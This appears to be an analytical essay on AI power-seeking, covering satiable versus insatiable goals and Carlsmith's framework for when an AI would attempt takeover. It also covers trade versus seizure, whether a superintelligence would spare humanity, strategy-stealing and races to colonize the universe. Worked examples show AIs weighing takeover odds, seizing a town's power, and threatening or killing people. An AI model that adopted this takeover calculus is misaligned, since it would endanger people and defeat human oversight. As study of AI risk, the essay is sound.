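A goal's simplicity affects an agent's reason to gather resources only indirectly, through whether the goal can ever be satisfied. Both simple and complex goals can be either satiable or insatiable, though people tend to imagine simple goals as insatiable and complex ones as moderate.

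| | Can be satisfied | Always gains from more |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | Make 32 paperclips | Make as many paperclips as possible |
| **Complex** | Keep one town's concerts, clinic and friendships going | Give as many people as possible a life with all of these |

An agent with the complex goal on the right would use up a galaxy as readily as one with the paperclip goal above it. Goals with diminishing returns fall between the two columns. An agent that values R gigawatts of power at R ÷ (R + 1) is 90 percent satisfied with 9 gigawatts and 99 percent satisfied with 99. It would still prefer more than 99, but the extra power could add at most one percentage point.

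An agent with a limited goal may still go to extremes to achieve it. Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. A commenter on *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?* gives a similar example, in which a lazy AI that wants 32 paperclips might build a second AI to do the job, and the second AI might work tirelessly to raise the probability that there are 32.

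Carlsmith points out that this makes sense only if the takeover is nearly free of risk. Suppose the AI is already 99.9 percent sure of its paperclip. If a takeover attempt carries a 1 percent chance that people shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip, the attempt lowers its confidence to 99 percent at best, so the AI does better by not attempting it.

Yudkowsky gives another reason to expect insatiable agents. In *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (2024), an essay about artificial superintelligences, he supposes that training leaves an AI with a hundred wants that nobody planned. If even one of them can always be served a little better with a little more energy, the AI has a use for all the energy there is. He adds that companies make money from AI systems that persist with hard problems, so a company that found it had built an easygoing one would build a different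 one. On his argument, an agent with complex values could still want all the energy there is, but some of its other 99 wants could count against taking everything.

### Easy and risky takeovers

Carlsmith breaks an AI's decision whether to take over the world into five factors. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), he illustrates a slightly revised version with an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. The factors, with her case alongside, are:

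- Satisfaction (S): how good the best alternative to a takeover is. She may like her job and salary.
- Ambition (A): how much the agent values the world it would have after succeeding. She would have the money but would spend her life on the run.
- Inhibition (I): how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way. She would have to lie and steal.
- Probability of success (p). She puts hers at about 50 percent.
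- Aversion to failure: how bad a failed attempt would be. She might go to prison.

If F is the value of a failed attempt, a simple way to combine the factors is that the agent attempts a takeover when

p × (A − I) + (1 − p) × F > S

Suppose two AI systems both score the world after a successful takeover at 100 and after a failed attempt at 0. The first has diminishing returns to energy and values its present allowance at 90. The second values every unit of energy equally and has 1 percent of what it could seize, so it values its present position at 1. An easy takeover succeeds 99.9 percent of the time and involves almost nothing that either AI minds doing (I = 1). A risky one succeeds 80 percent of the time and involves more that they mind doing (I = 5).

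| | Value of attempting | Contented AI (staying is worth 90) | Hungry AI (staying is worth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy takeover | 98.9 | Attempts | Attempts |
| Risky takeover | 76 | Stays | Attempts |

When a takeover is easy, the two behave alike, because even the contented AI can collect its last few points while giving up almost nothing. Appetite matters once there is a real chance of failure. Given the inhibitions that apply to the risky takeover, the contented AI would need a success rate above about 95 percent to attempt it, while the hungry one would need only a little over 1 percent. A strong enough inhibition can stop the hungry AI too. If the only route involved acts it scored at 99, the risky attempt would be worth 0.8 to it, and it would not try.

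Another reason inhibitions tend to fail in the easy case is that an AI with many routes to power can probably find one they don't cover, such as a deception that doesn't meet its own definition of lying. If it has only a few routes, people have a better chance of giving it an aversion to each.

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI takeover depend heavily on the easy case, and the table supports this. The arguments also depend on the AI caring about the distant future. An AI that has to deliver a coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a month. An AI that needed help from other AI systems with different values would have to share the gains with them, which would lower its ambition score.

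### Trade, and what it leaves out

Some people expect a strong agent to spare weaker ones because it can gain by trading with them. They often appeal to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates the law with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
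|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes all 60 buns and 15 of the hot dogs. Sylvania makes the other 45 hot dogs and swaps 15 of them for 30 buns. This saves Freedonia an hour, even though it is faster at both jobs.

The law of comparative advantage compares trade with leaving each other alone. It assumes that both countries continue to exist and keep what they own. A strong agent may instead be able to take the weaker one's land.

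Suppose the power plant on the island produces 1,000 kilowatts. The town uses 100, and the machine uses the other 900 to run copies of itself, at one kilowatt each. The machine needs its cables repaired. It can use 10 kilowatts to repair them itself, or give the town 4 kilowatts in exchange for doing it.

| | Copies the machine can run | Power left for the town |
|---|---|---|
| Leave each other alone | 890 | 100 kW |
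| Trade | 896 | 104 kW |
| Seize the town's power | 990 | 0 |

Both sides do better by trading than by staying isolated, as Ricardo's law implies, but the machine gets 94 more copies by seizing the power than by trading. If it lost nothing by seizing the power, it would prefer to trade only if the town's work saved it more than 104 kilowatts, which is more than the town lives on. Yudkowsky gives two precedents. Once there were cars, a horse's work was often worth less than its hay. Europeans who reached the Americas could profit more from the land than from trading with the people who lived on it.

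Trade may protect a weaker party for a long time if it does work that would take the stronger one a lot of resources. That protection weakens as the stronger party becomes more capable. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that a capable enough AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

### Fear of retaliation

In a comment on Carlsmith's framework, Matthew Barnett argues that wars are wasteful and risky, and that an AI that wanted paperclips could instead sell its labor lawfully and buy an enormous number of them. He adds that other AIs would have their own reasons to resist a conqueror, and he expects any future wars to have people and AIs on both sides. He also observes that violent takeovers are rare, even though nearly everyone lives among more powerful people who don't fully share their values.

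On the island, a small risk would change the machine's decision. If there were a one-in-ten chance that machines on neighboring islands would destroy it for attacking the town, the seizure would yield 891 copies on average, slightly fewer than the 896 from trade.

But the town can't frighten the machine, so its protection depends on the neighbors being strong enough to punish the machine and having a reason to do so. They might worry that the machine would come for them next. They might also prefer a share of the town's power. Barnett's observation about human society has the same limit, since no person has yet been so much stronger than everyone else that the rest could do nothing. Another commenter objected that a takeover need not be violent or unlawful. For example, an AI might lobby for the right to run factories that overheat the planet.

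Fear can also give the stronger side a reason to attack. Soares points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks killing them would be easier for the AI than protecting everything it owns from whatever they built next. Carl Shulman, a researcher, replied in a comment on the post that even several superintelligent guards for every human would use far less than a trillionth of the resources available to the AI's civilization.

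### How cheap it would be to spare Earth

Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Some people conclude from this that a superintelligence with a whole solar system to use would not need Earth's share.

Yudkowsky's essay is a reply to them. He pictures an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap so that Earth still gets daylight would reduce the energy it collects by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Arnault could easily afford a $77 gift, but he doesn't send one to everyone who would like it, because he would also have to want to.

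The estimate assumes that the gap follows Earth around its orbit. Leaving the whole orbit open would give up roughly one part in 23,000 of the Sun's output. But people could survive on much less than full daylight. Yudkowsky estimates that human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts in total, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that cared about people could therefore keep them alive even in a far smaller solar system. Without that care, it would have no reason to give up even this much energy.

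Yudkowsky's argument is sound but narrower than his essay's title suggests. He shows that even a small favor uses some resources, so an agent with no interest at all in the result won't do it, but he doesn't show that a superintelligence would be that indifferent. A commenter on the essay complains that he attacked a weak argument and left a better one, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, unanswered.

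The better argument starts from the same arithmetic. Suppose an AI values almost nothing but energy, but places a tiny weight on leaving Earth its sunlight. It will leave Earth its sunlight if that weight is greater than about one in 2.2 billion.

### Whether an AI would care slightly

Soares's post was about an AI with no such weight. He quotes Yudkowsky's line that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else". An indifferent AI can take the energy in Earth's plants and animals as well as the Sun's, even if the Sun has vastly more, and it will burn the forests if they yield more energy than harvesting them uses. Soares acknowledges that many horses outlived their economic use because people like horses, but he thinks making an AI care about people even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as giving it the right values altogether.

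Christiano answered that Soares had skipped the main question. He estimated that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone. Sparing people would mostly cause delay, since the fastest possible industrial growth would wreck the climate, and he guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI by about a month. With so little at stake, even a very slight preference for or against human survival would decide whether the AI spared people. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on the environment, on animals and on gods whose existence they doubt.

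They took up the question again in the comments on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Christiano argues from humans, the one kind of intelligent mind anyone has observed, who give some weight to what weaker creatures want, even creatures that can do nothing for them. He thinks that messy values with many parts have many chances to include a little of this concern, and that nothing in an AI's training would push hard against so small an amount. On this argument, an AI with complex values is more likely to spare people than one that only counts copies, even if both could use the whole Sun.

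Soares doubted that people have quite the preference Christiano described. He said he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. An AI with a slight interest in people might likewise replace them with something it liked better. Christiano replied that when ordinary people notice that those they are trying to help hate the help, they try something else. During the exchange, Soares moved somewhat towards the view that an AI with unintended values might keep people alive and change them to suit itself.

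Other commenters raised different doubts. One would spend a large part of his own money to end factory farming, but wouldn't mind if a perfect world had no chickens. An AI might object to cruelty without wanting people to go on existing. Another thought that an AI might, after long reflection, stop caring about the creatures that happen to exist and care more about better ones it could create. A third asked why an AI with a trace of kindness wouldn't also have a trace of cruelty. Christiano accepted that it might. He was objecting only to the prediction that AI systems would kill people out of pure indifference.

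Both sides recognized that one observed species is thin evidence about machines. Still, it makes near-certainty hard to defend in either direction, because the disputed preference could be a billion times weaker than an AI's main goal and still decide what happens to people. Christiano estimated that a takeover would have roughly a 50 percent chance of killing billions. He thought indifference was the least likely cause. An AI might have some other plan for Earth, or dislike people. A fairly weak AI might kill many people because it had no safer way to win. He thought the most likely cause was a war between powerful AI systems. An unopposed AI would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days, but in a war that delay could decide which side ends up with most of the resources, so both sides might decide they couldn't take the time to keep Earth livable.

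## Whether simple values win when competitors are equally capable

Suppose the machine and the town each own half of the island's power plant, have equally good engineers, and can't seize what the other has. Both want an unclaimed island nearby. The simplicity version of the claim predicts that the machine will get most of the new island, because it spends everything on expanding while the town also pays for concerts.

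The town can respond by putting off the concerts until no land is left to claim. If that always works, wanting concerts doesn't put the town at a disadvantage in the contest.

### Copying a rival's strategy

The general form of this reply comes from Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposes that AI systems with goals nobody intended control 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent. People might then hope to get about 99 percent of the influence over the long-run future. This hope depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that a similarly sized group of people could match any strategy the AI used to gain influence. Christiano adds that people don't yet know what they want in the long run, so the influence has to be flexible enough for them to decide later what to do with it.

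The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from game theory. In some board games, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use that strategy herself. The assumption is most plausible for money, because an AI that works for people can make the same investments as a paperclip maximizer, with the profits going to those people.

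Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* (2017) gives the mathematical argument. Its players divide a fixed total among themselves, and the rules treat every player alike. Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total if it knows how the other players choose their actions. For example, if 99 of 100 players form a coalition, k is 100. Each member chooses at random, with the same probabilities as the one outsider. All 100 players then behave alike, so each can expect a hundredth of the total, and the coalition can expect 99 hundredths. If the outsiders are a team, the coalition splits into teams of the same size, and each team independently copies the outsiders' strategy. This works even if the outcome depends on facts that nobody in the coalition knows.

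Nothing in the proof refers to what the players want. An outsider who wants paperclips does no better than one who wants concerts.

Copying protects a majority less well when it doesn't divide evenly into teams. Suppose five people each pick red or blue. Everyone who picked the more popular color pays a dollar, and those who picked the other color split the money. Two partners agree to pick different colors. If the other three all pick the same color, those three lose $3 in total. They do best by splitting two and one, but still lose 50 cents in total, because two of them match the partners' picks and the third is left over and pays. This is consistent with Taylor's theorem, which guarantees a three-fifths majority only half the total.

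The theorem guarantees nothing for a minority. Taylor also showed that in some games any majority can take nearly everything, so a town with 1 percent of the world's resources could not rely on copying. Copying is also difficult in practice, she pointed out, because the best way to gain resources depends on where an agent is. A plan to occupy the nearest mine is useless to someone who lives far from any mine. A copier has to adapt the plan to its own circumstances, and Taylor left open how to do this.

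In the real world the total isn't fixed either, because a war can destroy what the two sides are fighting over. Christiano still thinks a fixed total is close to the truth over the very long run, because most of the resources anyone could ever use are around distant stars. Nobody can affect those stars yet, and human decisions might speed up or delay their settlement by only a few decades.

### Eleven ways copying could fail

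Christiano concedes that he has no clean argument for the assumption. He treats it as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail, which differ in what gives the rival its advantage.

| How copying could fail | Source of the rival's advantage | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|
| People can build smart AI but can't give it their values | Simplicity | The most important failure |
| Institutions work better with some goals than others | Simplicity | A real problem, but a smaller one |
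| Some values are easier to persuade people of | Simplicity | Matters even before powerful AI |
| Some values are easier to write into an agreement | Simplicity | Probably not a big problem |
| Humans are easy to kill | Indifference | Manageable, at a price |
| Humans are easy to manipulate | Indifference | Possibly a huge liability |
| Reckless agents can take bigger risks | Indifference | Probably not a big deal |
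| People want things besides long-run influence | Indifference | Mostly small, though he isn't confident |
| Small groups can threaten to ruin everything | Neither | Unsure; could be a big deal |
| Each generation's values differ from the last | Neither | Important in the past, less worrying now |
| Civilizations like ours may exist in simulations | Neither | Strange, but no clear effect |

Simple values have the most direct advantage if they are easier to give to an AI. Christiano's extreme case is a world where every sufficiently smart AI tries to make paperclips, whatever its builders intended. Building a very smart AI would then be an excellent strategy for anyone who wanted paperclips, but it wouldn't work for people with other values.

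In less extreme cases, builders may have trouble because they can't check whether a goal has been met, and a goal's length is a poor guide to how easily it can be checked. A factory can test an engine part against a thousand pages of specifications, but nobody could count the copies produced by the much shorter goal "Make as many copies as possible, anywhere in the universe."

The same problem could affect institutions. If large groups of people work far better when they pursue something they can measure, a society might end up optimizing those measures even though few of its members care about them. Christiano thinks institutions still have less influence than people over what society pursues. A company may be smarter than any of its employees, but most of its influence turns into wages and dividends, which people spend on what they want.

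Persuasion could favor simple values even with no AI involved. Christiano suggests that people might be easier to convert to a simple ideology, such as maximizing the complexity of the universe, than to subtler values. Its followers could increase their numbers by recruiting, a strategy their opponents couldn't copy. He accepts that some changes of mind are improvements. But if someone searched through every possible argument for one that would convert people to this ideology, he wouldn't take the argument's success as a sign that they ought to believe it.

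Simple values may also make bargaining easier. Two AI systems that can write down their goals exactly could agree to pursue a weighted mixture of them and then work as one. People who haven't decided what they want can't do that, so they would need a way to govern what they produced together. One efficient coalition of AI systems could outgrow 99 quarrelsome human groups, each the same size as the coalition. Christiano thinks people could mostly avoid this disadvantage by dividing the proceeds fairly, voting on certain uses, or holding a lottery for control and bargaining before they know who will win.

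Indifference helps an agent in a conflict because it leaves the agent with less to protect. A machine that wants paperclips could threaten to release a plague, and people couldn't make the same threat in return. They might instead threaten the chip factories and power lines that machines depend on, which could be just as easy to wreck. People are also vulnerable if their AI has to consult them about what they value. An AI can serve very complex human values under the short instruction "do what Paul wants", but only while Paul is there to ask. An enemy could kill Paul or change his mind. Paul could protect himself by avoiding nearly all contact with other people, but he might reasonably refuse to live like that.

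Spending on the present has a similar effect. If the AI systems devote their whole 1 percent to the long-run future and people devote only a tenth of their 99 percent, the AI systems account for about 9 percent of the resources devoted to it instead of 1 percent. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, which a majority might recover by taxing those who save. Scruples about how to gain resources are harder to account for. If these scruples are strong, an agent without them could keep pulling ahead unless the majority agreed to stop it.

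A competitor's willingness to gamble can decide a contest even if nobody gambles. Suppose a mild town and a proud town both want the same island. The mild town moves first. It can concede, wait, or take a gamble with a 60 percent chance of winning the island and a 40 percent chance of ruining it for everyone. If it waits, the proud town gets the same three options. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning. Both towns value winning at 3 and a ruined island at 0. The mild town values its rival running the island at 2, but the proud town values that outcome at 0.

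If its turn comes, the proud town will gamble, because that is worth 1.8 to it and waiting is worth 1.5. The mild town can work this out in advance:

| The mild town's first move | What it can expect |
|---|---|
| Gamble | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Wait, and let the proud town gamble | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Concede | 2 |

The two towns have the same moves and the same odds, and their values could be equally complex. Ruin is no worse for the proud town than losing, so the other town concedes. Taylor's theorem doesn't apply because ruining the island would leave less to divide.

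Christiano thinks one threat might be serious, but neither trait explains it. A group with 1 percent of the world could threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half. Those who hold the other 99 percent can't do the same, because they have far more to lose. Small groups can also rely on larger ones to provide shared protection against disasters. Both advantages come from being small, so a small group of music lovers would have them too.

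Change between generations has been the most important source of value drift in the past. A sixteenth-century nobleman with very specific wishes for the future could do little to bring them about, because later generations decided for themselves. Christiano is about a tenth as worried about this as about other kinds of drift. His own values exist because earlier generations gave way, and he thinks later generations may be wiser still.

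Christiano thinks the assumption is not really true but is close enough to reason from. Besides copying, a large majority can also stop a minority from doing harm. One reviewer of the post thought the list showed that the assumption is mostly false. How much the failures matter depends on their size, which the list doesn't measure.

### Whether an AI that obeys people can keep up

People competing against AI systems would need AI systems of their own. Christiano wanted these to serve their users' short-term preferences, including the wish to remain in control, rather than a theory of what the users ultimately want. In the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Wei Dai objected that such an AI would inherit its users' mistakes. A rival AI could plan far ahead for its own goal, while the obedient one would depend on people who might not see what the rival was doing or understand it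 well enough to copy it. Dai also thought that even a one-time loss of influence could deprive people of much of the future's value.

Christiano replied that by short-term preferences he meant requests such as gaining influence that the user can direct later, not "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable." He also meant what users would prefer on reflection, which may not be what they ask for. In his view, the obedient AI would gain flexible influence with the same planning methods its rival used to make paperclips, so it would not have to watch the rival and imitate it. Its estimates of which resources mattered would draw on everything the rival might know.

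Dai was not satisfied, and compared the situation to a person playing chess against a superhuman program, who can see that the program is getting better positions but can't do anything about it unless she hands over every move to a program of her own. Dai suspected that Christiano used a narrow sense of "short-term preferences" to argue that his AI would be safe and a broad sense to argue that it would be competitive. Christiano accepted that the wording was confusing but thought that the big problems with his proposal lay elsewhere. He also thought his list of possible failures should include people giving their resources to an AI with the wrong values because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

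His answer works if people can build an AI that judges well on their behalf and are willing to rely on plans they don't fully understand. This brings back the first failure in the table. The objection has little to do with simplicity, though, because an AI with complex goals of its own would have the same advantage over one that kept waiting for instructions.

### Two ways to colonize a universe

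In 2012 Shulman tested the town's reply by imagining two civilizations that set out from neighboring stars at about the same time to colonize an otherwise empty universe. One wants to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, while the other only wants to expand as fast as it can. Both use probes that land, build more probes from local materials, and launch them.

Shulman argued that a civilization that wants happy lives would expand almost as fast as one that wants only to expand. It can spread at nearly full speed until it reaches the most distant galaxies available, and only then start on the happy lives. Its probes have to carry instructions for what to do later, but these might add only a billionth to the huge store of astronomical and technical data that any probe needs, and that data is only a small part of the probe's mass. Shulman put the loss of speed at perhaps a trillionth,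 which would leave the civilization a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years.

A probe travelling at close to the speed of light covers the missing 0.01 light-years in about four days. Ordinary accidents such as meteorite impacts would matter more than this delay. The trillionth is a guess, but even if the real figure were a million times larger, the expanders would lead by only 10,000 light-years, about a tenth of the width of the Milky Way.

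This most directly answers the idea that complex values are a burden in themselves, since a longer description only takes up a little more memory. A probe's instructions could even be short, because it might only need to follow orders that arrive later.

If there were always new territory to reach, even slightly slower probes would eventually lose nearly all of it to faster ones. A probe slower by one part in a trillion would be a trillion light-years behind after a trillion trillion light-years, and faster probes would have surrounded it long before then. But our universe is expanding, and more distant galaxies recede faster. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) uses an estimate that even a probe travelling at the speed of light can never reach galaxies that are now more than about 15 billion light-years away. Within that limit, a speed difference of one part in a trillion can't produce a large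 lead.

Shulman was responding to Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In Hanson's model, colonists land at a star, grow, and launch "seeds" toward other stars. Each star belongs to whoever lands first. The colonists' values vary or can change, and each colony chooses its own strategy. After enough generations, everyone at the leading edge travels at the highest speed that colonists can sustain, since anyone slower has dropped back. Life there is harsh, and on average only one of the seeds launched from a star survives to found another colony. Colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of settling down to enjoy their star.

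Hanson agreed with Shulman that patient colonizers could eventually control a large fraction of the resources left unburned, provided they began with a large share of the frontier. They would have to compete as hard as everyone else and use a star for their own purposes only once it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Computers can also compare redundant copies of their instructions and correct errors, so their goals need not mutate as genes do.

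The two disagree more about whether colonizers can keep their values over many generations than about whether complex values slow anyone down. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate. The number of generations also matters. Sandberg notes that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, which gives selection many generations to act. In an earlier model by Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, probes fly straight to distant galaxies, so there are few generations.

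Sandberg's own races show how copying affects the outcome. In one, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources sends a probe to a target 200 light-years away, and it arrives after 240 years. A poorer group's probe would take 361 years. But if the poorer group first spends time gathering resources from nearby space, it can arrive after 214 years and win. The richer group loses because it didn't gather those resources too, though it could have. Sandberg finds that when rivals from the same place can see each other's plans, the one with more resources wins. His calculation doesn't depend on what either group wants to do when it arrives.

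### Agents that want nothing but growth

Shulman's answer assumes that burning resources for speed stops being worthwhile for everyone at about the same time. In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith questioned this by considering agents that value growth and control for their own sake, which he called "locusts". Such an agent might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster, but colonizers who wanted happy lives in that galaxy would be reluctant to do so.

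A paperclip maximizer would be reluctant too. Its goal is very simple, but it needs matter to make paperclips, and it can't make them from a galaxy it has burned for fuel. Like the town, it wants to have as much as possible left at the end of a race.

Carlsmith separates two problems that people often treat as one. In the first, competition leaves every competitor worse off than some available alternative. For example, two countries may both spend heavily on weapons when both would prefer smaller arsenals. Agreements are hard to reach and enforce, but everyone has a reason to want one. In the second, one competitor likes what harms the others. Good values are then at a disadvantage, and appealing to a shared interest won't help because the competitors don't have one.

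In a simple model, two players each own half a galaxy and compete for another, empty one. Each burns some of what it owns to send out ships, and its share of the new galaxy equals its share of the total burned. If the players are the town and a paperclip maximizer, each does best to burn a quarter of a galaxy, half of what it owns. They split the new galaxy evenly, so the paperclip maximizer gets no advantage from its simple values. Each ends up with 0.75 galaxies, but would have had 1 if they had agreed to split the new galaxy without racing.

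Now replace the paperclip maximizer with a power-maximizer that wants new territory and sees no value in what it leaves behind. It burns its entire half. The town's best response depends on how much there is to win:

| Size of the prize (galaxies) | Amount the town burns | Town's share of the prize | Town's final holdings | Final holdings against a paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.63 |
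| 1 | 0.21 | 29% | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 50% | 5.00 | 5.00 |

When the prize is large, a competitor with complex values will also spend everything it has on the race, so it keeps up with the power-maximizer. Shulman makes this point about the early part of the race, when most of the universe is still unclaimed. The power-maximizer gains an advantage only when the remaining prize is small compared with the resources needed to win it. Even then, the competitor with complex values keeps something, as long as nobody can take what it already holds.

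The model also suggests that some power-maximizers would bargain. When the prize is one galaxy, the town could offer three quarters of it in exchange for not racing. The power-maximizer would otherwise win about 71 percent, so both sides would gain, with the town ending up with 0.75 galaxies instead of 0.59. The terms favor the power-maximizer, but the town avoids burning anything. An agent that enjoys the burning itself would refuse. This is the kind of agent Carlsmith said nobody could coordinate with. He acknowledged that the example was slightly unfair, because he had searched all possible values for ones that would make cooperation fail.

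Power-maximizers also gain little advantage if burning more resources doesn't make their probes faster. Sandberg calculates that collisions with dust and heating by interstellar gas limit how fast a probe can go. A civilization would have to harvest a region of space to launch probes at 87 percent of the speed of light. Launching them at speeds far beyond what he expects them to survive would require a region only 464 times as wide, which is still tiny compared with the space those probes could reach. He concludes that the physics doesn't support the prediction that settling the universe would waste a large part of it. However, he allows that rivals already at the speed limit might keep launching probes because each adds a small chance of success, and that colonists who had lost contact could waste a great deal if they hadn't set good rules beforehand.

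Sandberg assumes that nobody can gain by seizing what someone else has claimed, because the owner could destroy it first. He notes that this threat may not deter an invader who wants something other than resources. If defense in space took a lot of resources, everyone near a power-maximizer would have to keep building weapons, and Carlsmith points out that the power-maximizer would enjoy the arms race. One commenter on the talk was about 80 percent confident that defenders would have the advantage. On that basis, he estimated that leaving power-maximizers unrestrained would lose roughly 20 percent of the future's value on average. Another commenter asked why he was 80 percent confident, and the answer was mainly that distances in space are long and sending attackers takes a lot of resources.

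### What power-maximizers would leave behind

Carlsmith thinks a universe taken over by power-maximizers may be less bleak than the usual picture of a gray mass of identical replicators. The power-maximizers would have to design spaceships and outwit one another, so they would probably be extremely intelligent and keep learning. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. It might also be as varied as an ecosystem, with new strategies constantly replacing old ones.

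Carlsmith is less hopeful about other things that people value. He doesn't find missiles especially beautiful, though some people think that whatever works well is beautiful. Cooperation would survive where it was useful, but that is no reason to expect kindness toward the weak. He thinks such a world is likely enough to be very bad that nobody should simply let it happen, even though restraining competition also has serious dangers.

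### Simplicity or appetite

The simplicity of an agent's values and its appetite for growth can vary independently, because a simple goal can be satiable and a complex one insatiable. A warrior empire, for example, might have values as intricate as any human culture's, with epic poems, hundreds of ranks and a code of honor for every kind of battle. If everything it valued came from conquering new territory, it would use up a galaxy's resources as readily as a power-maximizer with a one-line goal.

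Among equally capable agents, an agent has an advantage if it wants resources only for further growth or has less to lose than its rivals. Simple agents may be more likely to fit this description, since "grow" is a short goal and an agent with many wants will usually have something it wants to keep. But simplicity itself gives no further advantage once the competition has begun.

Simplicity matters more before the competition starts, when someone has to put values into an AI or a treaty, or teach them to another person. Carlsmith separates the difficulty of giving an AI good values from any disadvantage those values bring once the AI has them. The argument from simplicity is strongest when it concerns the first problem. If people can't get complex values into a capable AI, no equally capable competitor will hold those values.

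## How small differences in growth decide which values survive

In a single race for an island, the town can put off its concerts and hold them once the race is over. But if the town and the machine must compete again every year, the town must either give up concerts for good or grow a little more slowly than the machine. The claim that long competition simplifies values depends on how much these small differences in growth add up to, and on whether the town can avoid them.

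### Compound growth

The usual description of such competition is the replicator equation, which the mathematicians Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. It gives the speed at which each type's share of the total changes:

change in share per year = share × (the type's growth rate − the average growth rate)

The average growth rate weights each type by its share. A type that grows faster than average increases its share, which raises the average, so a type with a middling growth rate can gain share at first and lose it later.

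Suppose a machine and a town start with equal wealth and each earns 5 percent a year. The machine reinvests its whole return. The town spends a fifth of its return on what it values, so its wealth grows at 4 percent. Total wealth grows at 4.5 percent in the first year, half a point faster than the town's, so the town's share falls from 50 percent by about a quarter of a percentage point.

| Year | Town's wealth | Machine's wealth | Town's share |
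|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 51 | 132 | 28% |
| 200 | 2,551 | 17,293 | 13% |
| 500 | 329 million | 39 billion | 0.8% |

After 500 years the town has fallen behind the machine but hasn't been displaced, since it is hundreds of millions of times richer than when it started. The machine can displace the town only if both need something scarce or if the machine can take what the town has. Suppose the two bid each year for the output of a 1,000-kilowatt plant and receive power in proportion to their wealth. The town's supply then falls from 500 kilowatts to about 8 over those 500 years. The town would keep its 500 kilowatts, however rich the machine became, if it owned half the plant outright, refused to sell and could defend it. Growth like this can't continue forever on a fixed stock of energy and matter, so scarcity is the case to worry about over long enough periods.

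The outcome also depends on how the town's spending grows. Wants that a fixed amount can satisfy hardly slow a group down. In the table, the town's spending on concerts grows in proportion to its wealth. If the town instead wants a fixed program of concerts that costs 1 percent of its original wealth every year, it spends the same amount in the first year, but its share never falls below 44 percent, because the concerts soon take up only a tiny part of its income.

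Having a simple goal doesn't protect an agent either. A paperclip maker that turned a fifth of its return into paperclips would also end up with 0.8 percent. This kind of selection favors reinvestment, and growth for its own sake is the only simple goal that requires nothing but reinvestment.

The replicator equation follows from arithmetic when each group grows at its own rate, but it is an assumption when people switch types by imitating one another. Lawrence Blume and David Easley are economists who study selection through trade, where wealth passes from some investors to others. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), they suspect that economists often use the equation for imitation only because game theorists traditionally do.

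### Which investors survive

In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that markets work like natural selection, in that businesses that behave as if they were maximizing profits grow and the rest lose their resources. Economists took decades to work out when something like this is true of investors.

In their first paper on the question, in 1992, Blume and Easley modeled traders who follow fixed rules for how much to save and what to bet on. If everyone saves at the same rate, the traders who maximize the expected logarithm of their next outcome eventually hold all the wealth. The expected logarithm measures long-run growth, unlike average winnings. A gambler who stakes everything on each toss of a favorable coin has the highest average winnings but goes broke at the first bad toss. If nobody follows the logarithmic rule, the best forecaster may not win.

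Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save. He found that among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately drive out those who don't. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to every Pareto-optimal allocation, meaning one in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In such an allocation, patience and beliefs completely determine who survives. For the simplest case, in which the same chances apply independently each period, their later survey gives a survival index:

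survival index = log(patience) − error in beliefs

Patience is the weight a trader gives to satisfaction one period from now, compared with satisfaction today. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the ones the trader believes. If a trader's index is below the highest in the market, their consumption falls towards zero.

Suppose traders bet every year on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time.

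| Trader | Patience | Believed chance of heads | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.95 | 60% | −0.051 |
| Mistaken | 0.95 | 50% | −0.071 |
| Mistaken but patient | 0.98 | 50% | −0.040 |

The accurate trader outlasts the equally patient trader who is wrong about the coin. But the third trader outlasts both, and market prices end up reflecting a 50 percent chance of heads. The accurate trader's wealth shrinks relative to the winner's by about 1.1 percent a year on average, close to the town's rate of decline in the 500-year example.

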